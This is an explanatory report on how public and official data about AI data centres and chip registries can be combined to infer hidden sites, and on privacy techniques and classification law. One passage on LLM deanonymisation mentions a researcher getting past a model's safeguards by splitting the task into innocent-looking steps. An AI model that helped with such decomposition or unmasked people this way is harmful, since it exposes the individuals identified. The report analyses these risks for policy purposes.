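- P and R, both opened in 2025: 36,000 chips

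Suppose an agency publishes the combined chip count for each pair of three sites: 30,000 for P and Q, 36,000 for P and R, and 26,000 for Q and R. These totals add up to 92,000 and count each site twice, so the three sites have 46,000 chips together. Subtracting each pair's total from 46,000 gives the count for the remaining site, which is 16,000 for R, 10,000 for Q and 20,000 for P. Rounding every total to the nearest 5,000 would barely help, because a reader would still get P and Q exactly right and put R at 15,000.

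In "Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy" (2003), the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that an attacker can reconstruct almost all of a database from slightly wrong counts. Their example database records a secret yes or no for each of n people. An attacker may pick any group and ask how many of its members are a yes, and each answer is made slightly wrong to protect the secrets. Each answer rules out every version of the database that would have produced a very different count. After enough questions about random groups, the only versions left are nearly identical to the real one.

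Dinur and Nissim showed that this attack works, with a manageable number of questions and an ordinary amount of computing, whenever the errors are much smaller than the square root of n, the number of people in the data. For 10,000 people the square root is 100, so errors of only a few people would not protect them. An attacker with unlimited time could succeed against larger errors, up to a small fraction of n. The only defences are to answer fewer questions or make the answers much less accurate.

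The US Census Bureau later used the published tables from its 2010 census to reconstruct a record of block, age, sex, race and ethnicity for every person in the country, and 46% of the reconstructed records exactly matched real ones. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that random guessing would also have produced many matches. Their criticism weakens the evidence that census tables exposed people, but it does not challenge the mathematics of reconstruction.

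A registry of AI sites has far fewer entries than a census, so the errors needed to hide individual sites are larger relative to the totals. An error equal to the square root of the number of entries is 1% of 10,000 but 29% of 12, although the proof concerns large databases and is only a rough guide for twelve sites. However, the attack needs many overlapping totals. A rival could learn almost nothing about individual sites from one national figure a year, but might reconstruct the whole registry if the government offered an online tool for sorting chips by county, operator, customer and age.

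### Differential privacy

In 2006 Nissim, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and Adam Smith published a method that limits what a reader can learn from a release, whatever else the reader knows. It became known as differential privacy, and the Census Bureau adopted it for the 2020 census. The publisher adds random noise to each figure, so that any given result is almost as likely with a particular contributor in the data as without it:

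probability of a result with the site ≤ e^ε × probability of the same result without it

Under differential privacy, the publisher chooses a value ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more protection. With ε = 1, no published result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with a given site in the data as without it, or the reverse. A rival who thought there was a 50% chance that a secret site existed could become at most 73% sure after reading the figure.

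In the standard version for totals, the average size of the noise is

average error = most that one contributor can change the total ÷ ε

The cost therefore depends on what the publisher wants to hide. For the invented country's total of 200,000 chips, with ε = 1:

| What the noise must hide | Most it can change the total | Average error | Error as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1 | 1 | 0.0005% |
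| One server | 8 | 8 | 0.004% |
| Any site of up to 100,000 chips | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| Any operator of up to 118,000 chips | 118,000 | 118,000 | 59% |

Hiding a single chip or server takes so little noise that the published total stays accurate, but no rival cares about one server. Hiding site 1 takes so much noise that the total becomes useless. The government might announce 90,000 or 320,000 chips when the true total is 200,000, and about 7% of the time the published figure would be below zero. If the same 200,000 chips were spread over sites of no more than 200 chips each, the average error would be only 200 chips, or 0.1%.

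Publishers sometimes reduce the noise by capping how much each contributor counts. With a cap of 10,000 chips per site, the average error would fall to 10,000. But the capped total for the twelve sites is 78,000, because the cap discards 90,000 of site 1's chips and many of those at the three large cloud sites. The total would be fairly precise but would omit many of the chips that matter most.

Repeated releases also weaken the protection, because their values of ε add up. If the government published a new noisy total every month with ε = 1, a year of releases would have a combined ε of 12, which guarantees very little. If the number of chips didn't change, a reader could average the twelve totals so that their random errors partly cancelled out, reducing the average error from 100,000 chips to about a third of that. To keep the combined ε at 1, the government would have to set ε to 1/12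 each month, and the noise would then average 1.2 million chips, six times the true total.

Differential privacy is a good way to publish statistics about many small users of AI chips, such as universities that rent a few servers each. But when one site accounts for half of a national total, differential privacy can't keep the total accurate and also hide that site's contribution.

### The EU's data-centre database

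Energy regulators, who are compiling the largest official datasets on data centres, have mostly relied on the cruder method of publishing summaries and keeping the rest secret. In the EU, operators must report to a central database if a data centre has at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment, according to the law firm DLA Piper. That is about 500 AI chips at the earlier round figure of 1 kW per chip. The reports cover energy and water use, among other things, rather than the number of chips, but an analyst can roughly estimate the number of chips from energy use, as the last section showed.

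In March 2024 the European Commission adopted a regulation whose Article 5 obliges the Commission and member states to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres". As a result, the public sees only broad national figures. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, traced the clause to Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. The Commission's draft of December 2023 had said only that the data would be "published in aggregated form". Early in 2024 Microsoft and DigitalEurope proposed identical wording for a new article, which would also block freedom of information requests, and the Commission adopted it almost word for word.

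The Commission told the journalists that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. Ten legal scholars told them that the clause could break EU transparency rules, particularly the EU's obligations under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. The parent directive also seems to require more openness. In a draft of a later regulation, the European Commission (2026) says the directive requires data centres to publish certain information about themselves and an EU database to contain that information in aggregated form.

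Sources close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that each site's figures are kept secret because operators might stop reporting if the public could see them. Even with this secrecy, only about 770 data centres, or 36% of those that should have reported, had done so by April 2026, and the Commission considered just 80% of the data accurate and reliable. These gaps make the national totals poor statistics, but they also make it harder to work out a site's figures by subtraction, because an outsider doesn't know which sites a total includes.

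In May 2026 members of the European Parliament, including Alexandra Geese and Lynn Boylan, demanded that the Commission drop the secrecy clause, as Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* reported. The Commission's draft would disclose slightly more by giving each data centre a public sustainability label, but the law firm Philip Lee explains that everything else an operator reports about a site would stay confidential.

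### American energy surveys

The United States started later, in March 2026, when the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, launched three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, in Washington state, and in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. The EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centres in these areas and asked each to report on at least one. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the EIA (2026) said it was asking about annual electricity consumption, floor area, on-site generation, cooling and "server metrics", among other things. It planned a second round of pilots in at least three more states, followed by a mandatory national survey.

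On 27 November the EIA proposed that survey, Form EIA-872. It would cover every data centre designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment, and the EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The notice doesn't list the questions or specify whether companies would have to answer. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and the EIA plans to run the survey that year.

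The EIA would publish the results only in aggregate, under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. That law allows an agency to use such data only for statistics, and makes deliberate disclosure by staff a crime. These protections are much stronger than those for the Commerce Department's proposed record of exported chips, whose whole purpose is enforcement. The EIA would still have to run tests like the p% rule before publishing figures by state, because one or two companies may own most of the data centres in some states.

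Other American records may hide individual sites less well. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), reports that Congress passed a bill on 1 December that requires the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, a survey of the electricity industry. The EIA already publishes much of that survey utility by utility, so the entry for a small utility with one large data centre could expose that data centre unless the agency treats the new data differently. 商傳媒 also reports that federal energy regulators have approved a plan for utilities to list customers who use 50 MW or more in a register of large loads. At 1 kW per chip, a 50 MW site could hold about 50,000 AI chips. The register would list these customers individually, and it would be short and contain mainly the sites a rival would most want to find.

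Texas has chosen something between the two. Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's main grid operator, ERCOT, to collect details of proposed data centres. ERCOT wants to publish their water use, electricity demand and noise levels (Foxhall, 2026, *ERCOT wants data centers to publicly disclose project details*). On 3 December it said it would give each project's county instead of its exact coordinates, and only if the developer agreed. By then, the developers of six of the 433 projects had agreed (Skinner, 2026, *Texas makes it harder to track where new data centers are*).

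Replacing coordinates with a county makes each record less precise but still leaves one record per project, so it gives none of the protection of a total. Texas has 254 counties and, on average, fewer than two projects per county. In a rural county with only one proposed data centre, the county's name and the project's electricity demand would identify the site as surely as its coordinates.

### Security or commercial secrets?

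The developers in Texas cited "security concerns" when they objected to coordinates, but the EU clause justifies secrecy by the "commercial interests" of data-centre owners. That wording supports critics who say the clause protects companies. Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam who estimates AI's environmental footprint, told Schmidt and Joyner that the industry has "a real interest in keeping the numbers hidden". A company might want to hide a site's electricity use from competitors who could use it to estimate the company's costs, or from neighbours worried about their water supply.

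American supporters of disclosure make a similar argument about household bills. Senator Elizabeth Warren said in a statement from her office (2026) that Americans deserve to know how much energy data centres use and how that affects what they pay. The industry has resisted such surveys before. In 2024 the EIA used emergency powers to start a survey of cryptocurrency mines but halted it after mining interests sued, according to Kearney's report on the new pilots.

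The security argument is weakest for the location of a large site, which is hard to hide and may already be on a community group's map. A site's yearly electricity use is harder to judge, because publishing it would help residents and researchers far more than it would help an attacker choose a building, but it would also give a rival a rough idea of the site's capacity. Monthly figures would be riskier, because in the invented registry they were enough to show when Quill began and ended a training run.

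Kristina Irion, who teaches information law at the University of Amsterdam, wants officials to decide case by case what to protect as a commercial secret. The same approach would suit security claims, since a hospital's server room and a defence ministry's cluster need different treatment. But officials would have to check each decision against everything they had already released. If they published the figures for every data centre in a county except the defence ministry's, anyone with the county total could find the ministry's figure by subtraction.

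## How much can outsiders already piece together?

Companies, newspapers, local governments and researchers already publish information about data centres, so officials who check a new release only against their own earlier releases will miss much of what a rival can read. A registry adds only what the rival couldn't learn from those sources.

Epoch AI's online database of AI data centres, launched in November 2025, is one of the most detailed public collections. In late 2026 it listed 96 sites, with enough power for 15.1 GW of computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that on 3 December the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

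### Finding a data centre

A search for a data centre usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or a rumour. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers looked through satellite images of the county until they found a large area of freshly cleared land. They then compared the buildings there with a known Amazon data centre in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus project, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

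Seen from above, an AI data centre differs from a warehouse or factory in having cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation close by. The cooling is the hardest to conceal. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that owners need massive chillers to stop billions of dollars of equipment from overheating.

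Permits can reveal details that satellite images don't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number and capacity of its generators. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak power, though this is now less reliable for the largest sites. An application may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings.

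Companies and utilities disclose some of the rest themselves. In its 2024 impact report, the developer Crusoe gave the power capacity and number of GPUs at Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's Texas campus. The same year, MISO, an American grid operator, reported requests for large new power connections, many of them for data centres.

### From cooling fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much computing equipment a building can hold. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate a unit's capacity from features visible in satellite images, such as the number and width of its fans. It then calculates

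power for computing = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. The model estimated their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

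The number of chips follows from the power:

number of chips = power for computing ÷ (power of one chip × overhead for servers and network)

Suppose a building has 100 MW for computing, each chip draws 1 kW, and other equipment raises the power needed per chip by a factor of 1.74, which Epoch AI uses for some servers. The building then holds about 57,000 chips. If nobody has disclosed which chips are inside, the researchers infer the chip model from what the owner was buying shortly before the building opened.

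Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For the building above, that means anywhere from about 41,000 to 80,000 chips, even if the guess about the chip model is right. Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it. But they had tuned the model partly on those same figures, so it may do worse at new sites.

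Outside researchers once calculated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, an impossible figure for a building of its size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Independent sources help catch such mistakes. For Stargate Abilene, six estimates based on company reports, cooling equipment and other evidence ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and the researchers settled on 147 MW.

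The largest site in the database by electrical power is Amazon's 1,037 MW site for the AI developer Anthropic, in New Carlisle, Indiana. The largest by computing power is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, according to Epoch AI.

The method works much less well for small sites. Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses many data centres below 100 MW. It also acknowledges that Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, though a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips. In the invented registry, only site 1 reached 100 MW. The defence ministry's site 7 needed 4 MW at most, and probably nobody would notice it from its cooling.

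A rival government probably knows more than the public database contains, because it may have its own satellites and spies and could try to buy commercial data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a data-centre model that also relies on satellite images. The 46% is therefore better read as a minimum for what a well-funded intelligence service could know.

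### Maps of the rest of the world

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, published a dataset of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. In 2024 they asked the AI search tool Perplexity whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres or supercomputers. They ran ordinary searches where it found nothing clear, and a person reviewed every entry. They found projects in 123 countries.

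The dataset has 26 variables for each project, including its cost, owner, intended use, delays, and the companies and governments involved. It shows who controls computing abroad more clearly than how much exists. American companies operated 18% of the projects, or 48% by value. Richardson and colleagues used investment as a stand-in for computing power because most projects had not disclosed their GPU counts. They could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, and they warn that some governments, including China's, deliberately underreport what they build.

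To find out where customers can rent AI chips, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins at Oxford checked which "regions" of large cloud companies, meaning the groups of data centres offered to customers, had GPUs (*Compute North vs. Compute South*). TIME reported in 2024 that they had found regions with GPUs in only 30 countries. Eight American regions offered H100s and no Chinese region did, although Chinese buyers had obtained some of these chips through smugglers. A later census counted 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips, in 33 countries (ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*).

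The Oxford map leaves out chips that governments own, chips that companies keep for their own use, and AI chips other than GPUs. It also counts regions, so a region with 1,000 GPUs looks the same as one with 100,000. The researchers had wanted the chip counts that a registry would contain, but found that cloud companies treat them as "highly confidential information".

### Why Epoch AI hid its Chinese entries

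*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Epoch AI's previous database, which listed more than 500 GPU clusters, covered 10–20% of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), the compilers concealed the names of clusters in China and Hong Kong in the public version, rounded their figures to one significant digit, and removed the links to sources. They kept the full records for trusted researchers who ask. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* also omits the method used to find Chinese clusters.

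The compilers judged their compilation too revealing to publish in full because they feared it would expose their sources. Chinese websites cited in earlier reports had since lost information or begun to serve malware. Epoch AI also refers to reports that China had become less open because American think tanks were paying more attention to it. Each source was a public web page, but a full list would have shown Chinese owners which pages to take down.

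The owners had reason to be careful. Pilz and colleagues report that announcements of new Chinese supercomputers had frequently led to American sanctions, and that China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, the public ranking of supercomputers, in 2022.

Rounding to one significant digit protects some clusters much better than others. A published figure of 10,000 chips could stand for anything from 9,500 to nearly 15,000, so the true number may be almost 50% higher. A figure of 90,000 narrows the range to between 85,000 and 95,000, which is precise enough for most purposes. Removing the name also does little to hide a country's largest cluster if a newspaper has already reported its approximate size.

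Users of the data have to allow for what is missing. A Federal Reserve (2026) note treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because the data covers only some systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

The newer database does name Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia with 170 MW of computing equipment, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, and gives a dated history of each building. The researchers concluded that three buildings were operating because satellite images showed the coloured streaks that spinning fans leave. For one of the three, they also relied on the cars parked outside.

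The most likely reason for the change is that satellite images, which Huawei can't delete, have replaced web pages as the main source. But this doesn't fully explain it, because the entry also relies on a local government's announcement about one building and a reported figure for how full the server racks are. Officials could still remove pages like those or stop publishing them.

### What a registry would add

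| Question | What outsiders can find out now | What a detailed registry would add |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips does a site have? | A rough estimate for most large sites | The exact number and model |
| Who uses them? | Usually the owner, but often not the user | The customer's name |
| What is the site doing? | When buildings open and whether the fans are running | Power readings that could date a training run |
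| Are there small or military sites? | Very little, unless a document mentions them | Any site with registered chips |
| Where are the smuggled chips? | Rough totals | Their last declared address |

Customers are hard to identify because most leading AI developers rent their chips, as Epoch AI notes in its data on chip ownership. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this "speculative", even though the site is well documented. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China is using its computing power without something like a requirement that sellers identify their customers.

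Outsiders can sometimes get part of the answer from job advertisements, which have to describe the skills a company needs. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* covers six Chinese AI companies. ByteDance, for instance, wanted an engineer to improve how its models run on GPUs. Epoch AI's researchers concluded that Chinese developers still depended on Nvidia but were exploring Chinese alternatives. The postings don't give the number of chips or their location.

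Outsiders can see only roughly how a data centre is being used. A satellite can show that fans are turning, and a drone with a thermal camera can show that a building is warm, but neither is likely to distinguish a training run from a busy week of serving users. Epoch AI puts average power use at 60–80% of capacity, but this is a typical range for data centres in general and doesn't show what a particular site did in a given month.

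Documents can reveal sites that their owners have good reason to keep quiet about. Bloomberg journalists went through Chinese investment approvals, tenders and company filings and found plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in 39 data centres, with about 80,500 of them in a single county in Xinjiang (Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*). The plans don't prove that the companies ever obtained the chips.

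Researchers can only estimate how many chips have been smuggled. Epoch AI does this in two ways, from evidence of chips leaving lawful supply chains and from evidence of their resale in China. A registry would not list the true locations of smuggled chips, and would keep showing each one at its last declared address until it failed a check. If Chinese intelligence stole the registry and knew where some smuggled chips really were, it could see which ones the Americans had missed, and so which checks were easiest to evade.

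### Does AI make compiling cheaper?

People who compile information about computing already use AI for the tedious parts. Pilz and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract about 2,500 possible AI supercomputers from more than 20,000 web pages. Epoch AI uses AI tools to search local permit databases. In both cases people still checked the results, and an Epoch AI employee rechecked more than 500 important clusters.

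The best measurements of how much cheaper AI makes this work come from research on identifying people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and account handles, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the users, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

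These users had never tried to hide, so Lermen and colleagues expect most anonymous accounts to be much harder to identify. They also tested the agent on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some details to protect the scientists' identities. Of the 125 scientists interviewed, 33 had talked about their past research, and the agent named 11 of those 33. The researchers judged nine of the 11 names to be right but couldn't confirm this. Li had earlier identified six of 24 scientists from the same interviews, after splitting the task into innocent-looking steps to get round the AI model's safeguards. Lermen and colleagues didn't need to do this.

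In a further experiment, most of AI's advantage came from reasoning about likely matches. The task was to match Hacker News accounts to a large set of LinkedIn profiles, with 99% of the claimed matches required to be correct. An older method that compares structured data found 0.1% of the true matches. A language model that summarised the posts and searched for similar profiles found 4.4%. When a model also reasoned about the best candidates before choosing one, the figure rose to 45.1%. On a harder task, linking people's accounts across Reddit's film forums, the full method found only 2.8% and the older one found none.

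Lermen and colleagues argue that the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would, and that the main change is the lower cost. At their prices, 10,000 attempts would cost $10,000 to $40,000. By comparison, the Yale group needed 99 person-weeks in 1951 to write one report on the American armed forces.

Nobody in these experiments tried to identify data centres. The lack of thousands of forum posts to search could hinder an attacker, but permits, tenders and job advertisements could help, and there are far fewer data centres than people to choose between. An AI agent could plausibly match many of the anonymised Chinese clusters, particularly the large ones, to news reports.

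The US government has started to treat scattered public information as a military problem. GAO's *Information Environment* (2025) describes the mosaic effect in public data about the armed forces and adds that AI could help combine such data faster and more accurately.

GAO's investigators looked for such data themselves. In one scenario, they combined Navy press releases about an aircraft carrier's port visits with coordinates from ship-tracking websites and posts by sailors' families. An enemy could use this information to project the ship's route and attack it, or sabotage it in port. Researchers at Duke University had also bought details of individual service members from data brokers for as little as 12.5 cents each.

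Pentagon officials called the scenarios realistic and told GAO that they had seen family members targeted during deployments. But the scenarios were hypothetical, and GAO didn't test how much AI would help an enemy. GAO found that eight of the ten military organisations it examined had not assessed the threat in all the required areas, mostly because they had looked only at operations security. The Pentagon accepted 11 of GAO's 12 recommendations and part of the other.

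### Is secrecy futile, or more important?

If anyone can compile public information for a few dollars, it is tempting to conclude that secrecy about data centres is pointless. For the location and approximate size of a large site, this is mostly right, because a rival that cares can take its own pictures. (Whether earlier publication also defeats a legal claim to secrecy is a separate matter.)

But when information is easy to compile, each new release can also be more dangerous, because outsiders can combine it with what they have already gathered to infer something undisclosed, just as the known numbers in Sherman Kent's equation, 2 + 1 + X = 5, reveal X.

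Which argument is stronger depends on the record. Suppose a rival estimates from satellite images that a site has 100,000 H100s, and that this is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. It believes that the site's owner has trained a large model there, but knows only that the run took between 30 and 120 days. If the chips achieved 40% of their top speed, the rival's estimate of the run's size depends on what else it learns:

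| What the rival learns | Number of chips | Length of run | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 71,000–140,000 | 30–120 days | 0.7–5.8 × 10^26 |
| The exact number of chips | 100,000 | 30–120 days | 1.0–4.1 × 10^26 |
| That the run took 90 days | 71,000–140,000 | 90 days | 2.2–4.4 × 10^26 |

Without the exact number of chips or the length of the run, the highest estimate is about eight times the lowest. Knowing only the number of chips reduces this to four times, and knowing only the length of the run reduces it to two. For a large site that satellites have already photographed, a few months of power readings, which can show how long a run lasted, would therefore help a rival more than a perfect inventory.

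At a small site like the defence ministry's, by contrast, power readings might reveal little without an address and a customer's name.

The public information that can be combined with a release also keeps growing. Epoch AI's older dataset covered 10–20% of the world's AI computing power in March 2025, and its newer one covered an estimated 46% in December 2026. The comparison is rough because the two datasets define their entries differently. Still, officials who publish a figure because it is harmless today should expect rivals to have much more data to combine it with in a year or two.

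## When does the law treat a compilation as secret?

If the Commerce Department builds its record of exported chips, it may decide that each entry is harmless but that the whole record should be secret. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets the rules for most classified information in the United States, allows this. Under section 1.7(e), officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items "if the compiled information reveals an additional association or relationship". That association or relationship must meet the order's ordinary standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

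The order was still in force in late 2026. Michael Thomas, who directs the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees classification across the government, wrote in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026) that the order defines the rules. The wording of section 1.7(e) is older than the order. The Federation of American Scientists quoted an identical clause from the previous order, which President Bush signed in 2003.

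### What section 1.7(e) requires

The order defines a compilation as "an aggregation of preexisting unclassified items of information". A registry in which every entry stays readable fits this definition. A total is a new piece of information, because somebody has to calculate it, so it falls outside the definition. An official who thinks the number of chips in the country is sensitive can classify that number without relying on section 1.7(e).

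The compilation must also reveal an "association or relationship". Linking two records through a serial number clearly does this, and comparing one site's records over several months probably does too. It is less clear whether a long list qualifies merely because a reader can count its entries. The Atomic Energy Commission's 1959 warning covered both association and "a significant quantity or rate", but section 1.7(e) doesn't mention quantity. An official could argue that a total shows how the sites relate to the whole country's capacity, though this stretches the wording.

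The new relationship must then pass the same test as any other secret. It has to fall into one of eight categories, which include military plans and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of infrastructure relating to national security. An official with classification authority must also expect its unauthorised disclosure to damage national defence or foreign relations, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The expected damage determines the level:

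- Confidential: damage
- Secret: serious damage
- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage

When there is significant doubt, officials should leave the information unclassified or choose the lower level. When they assess the damage, they may consider the information's "provenance" as well as its content, which helps explain why an official list of data centres can be more sensitive than an outsider's list of the same buildings. Officials can't classify information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, so Commerce couldn't classify its record just to hide the identities of Nvidia's customers from its rivals.

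Finally, the individual items must not already reveal the relationship. Suppose the invented registry belonged to the US government. A single entry for site 7 shows that the defence ministry rents computing there. Section 1.7(e) would not apply to that fact, so officials would have to classify the individual entries.

| What a reader could learn | Where it comes from | Could section 1.7(e) apply? |
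|---|---|---|
| Hospitals rent chips at site 10 | One entry | No, and the fact is probably harmless |
| The defence ministry rents chips at site 7 | One entry | No, because the entry already reveals it |
| Site 7 went from 17% to 93% busy | Power readings from two months | Probably, if the change could reveal military plans |
| An attacker must disable two of Birch's three cloud sites | The entries for all three | Probably, as a vulnerability |
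| The country has 200,000 AI chips | Every entry | Unclear, because a quantity may not be a "relationship" |

### How officials would classify a registry

Only certain senior officials can decide for the first time that something is classified. They usually write their decisions into a guide, which other employees then apply. Under ISOO's *Classified National Security Information* (2010), the directive that implements the order, an employee may classify a compilation if existing guidance already covers it, but must otherwise refer it to an official with the necessary authority.

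Nearly all classification is routine, derived from earlier decisions. According to ISOO figures in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, agencies made 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year with government-wide data. How chip records are treated would therefore depend mostly on how someone at Commerce worded a classification guide.

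A classified compilation can look odd. Every line may carry a "(U)" for unclassified while the top of the page says "Secret". The directive therefore requires clear instructions on when the individual portions form a classified compilation and when they don't. For the invented registry, the instructions might be:

> Each chip's entry is unclassified by itself. Entries that together show how busy a government customer's site has been over more than one month are Secret.

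An employee could then tell an inspector where one chip should be without treating the answer as secret. But software has to follow the instructions too. If a database can't determine the right marking for each search result, the directive's default is to mark the result at the highest level of anything in the database and add a warning. In a registry with this limitation, a search for one harmless chip could come back marked Secret.

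In a dozen instructions in July 2008, the Chief of Naval Operations told Navy officials to consider classification by compilation when updating their guides, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The reason was "the large volume of data transmitted and stored" on Navy networks and websites. The quoted passage doesn't give a number of records at which a collection becomes sensitive.

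Commerce wouldn't have to decide whether to classify its registry before building it. Officials may classify undisclosed information even after somebody requests it, but they must do so document by document, and the agency's head, deputy head or another designated senior official must take part or direct the work. Once the department had released the registry, it could reclassify it only if it could reasonably recover the copies without drawing undue attention to them. That would be practically impossible for a file that thousands of people had downloaded.

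Classification also expires. Officials should choose an expiry date within ten years if they can. Otherwise, the period is normally ten years and usually 25 at most. A list of chips may become outdated well before then as owners replace their hardware, but the addresses of the buildings could stay useful for decades.

### What if a company holds the list?

The order covers only information that the US government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. This is the most important limit for compute monitoring, because companies hold most of the data. If Nvidia used its own software to keep a live list of every chip it had sold, no official could classify that list under the order just because China would find it useful.

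Commerce could obtain a copy under the proposed Chip Security Act. It would control that copy and could classify it if it met the other conditions. But Nvidia would still have the original, and classifying Commerce's copy wouldn't by itself give the government control over records that Nvidia made for its own business. In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist, the Oak Ridge classification officer, made a related argument about an earlier order. He reasoned that if the government doesn't guard any of the individual items, it lacks the control that the order requires and so shouldn't classify the compilation.

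Who controls the records is less clear when the law requires a company to create them. A report to Commerce that a chip has failed its location check is plausibly information produced for the government. The case is weaker for the company's inventory, which it needs anyway to run its business. A contract could settle the matter by putting the records under an agency's control.

If contractors or licensees create information that they think needs classification, the order asks them to protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide. Some chip exporters hold Commerce licences, so this may apply to them. But the agency can classify what they send only if the government owns or controls it or somebody produced it for the government.

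Congress has gone further in a few fields. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 can make information about nuclear weapons secret without explicitly requiring that the government own it, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials order private inventors to keep a patent application secret. Congress could pass a similar law for chip locations. The June version of the Chip Security Act instead relies on the confidentiality rules for export licences.

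The government has even less power over a private compilation from public sources. Before the United States entered the Second World War, Edmund Heine gathered information about the American aircraft industry from magazines, newspapers, trade fairs and correspondence, and sent reports on it to Germany. A jury convicted him of espionage. A federal appeals court reversed that conviction in 1945, though it upheld his separate conviction for failing to register as a foreign agent. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the information was available to anyone willing to "take the pains to find, sift and collate it". By the same reasoning, Epoch AI does not commit espionage when it estimates the size of data centres from permits and commercial satellite images.

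### What protects company records instead?

Under the confidentiality rules for export licences, Commerce must withhold applications and related information unless it decides that release is in the national interest. Congressional committees can still obtain the records, although the law limits what they may disclose. These rules would be enough to refuse most requests from journalists or foreign companies, so Commerce wouldn't need to classify the registry to avoid publishing it.

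Classification would mainly change how the department stores and shares the records. Staff would need security clearances and approved computer systems, which would make theft harder. Classification would also make the registry harder to use, because an auditor in Malaysia or a data-centre manager checking a serial number would normally have no clearance. That is a serious disadvantage for a system that may depend on private companies to do the checks.

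One exemption to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public access to federal records, protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court interpreted this exemption broadly in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much money each shop received from food stamps. The Court ruled that the figures were confidential because the shops kept them private and the government had promised to do the same. The shops didn't have to prove that disclosure would cause them substantial competitive harm.

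Cloud companies would have a strong case under that ruling. They already keep their chip counts secret, and the June amendment would promise them confidentiality. The case would be weaker for the address of a building that its owner had already advertised.

Trade-secret law gives companies some protection for data they never report. Quist noted in 1991 that courts wouldn't protect a mere combination of widely known industrial processes, but might protect one that was unique and gave its owner an advantage. Federal law now treats a compilation as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and its secrecy has economic value. A vendor's private list of customers and chip locations could easily meet both conditions.

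A person who steals trade secrets to benefit a foreign government can go to prison for up to 15 years, but that threat does little to deter a hacker in Beijing. Trade-secret law also protects the list as the vendor's property, even when the main danger is to the country. The vendor could therefore publish the list, sell it to a market-research firm or store it carelessly, subject to its contracts and other laws.

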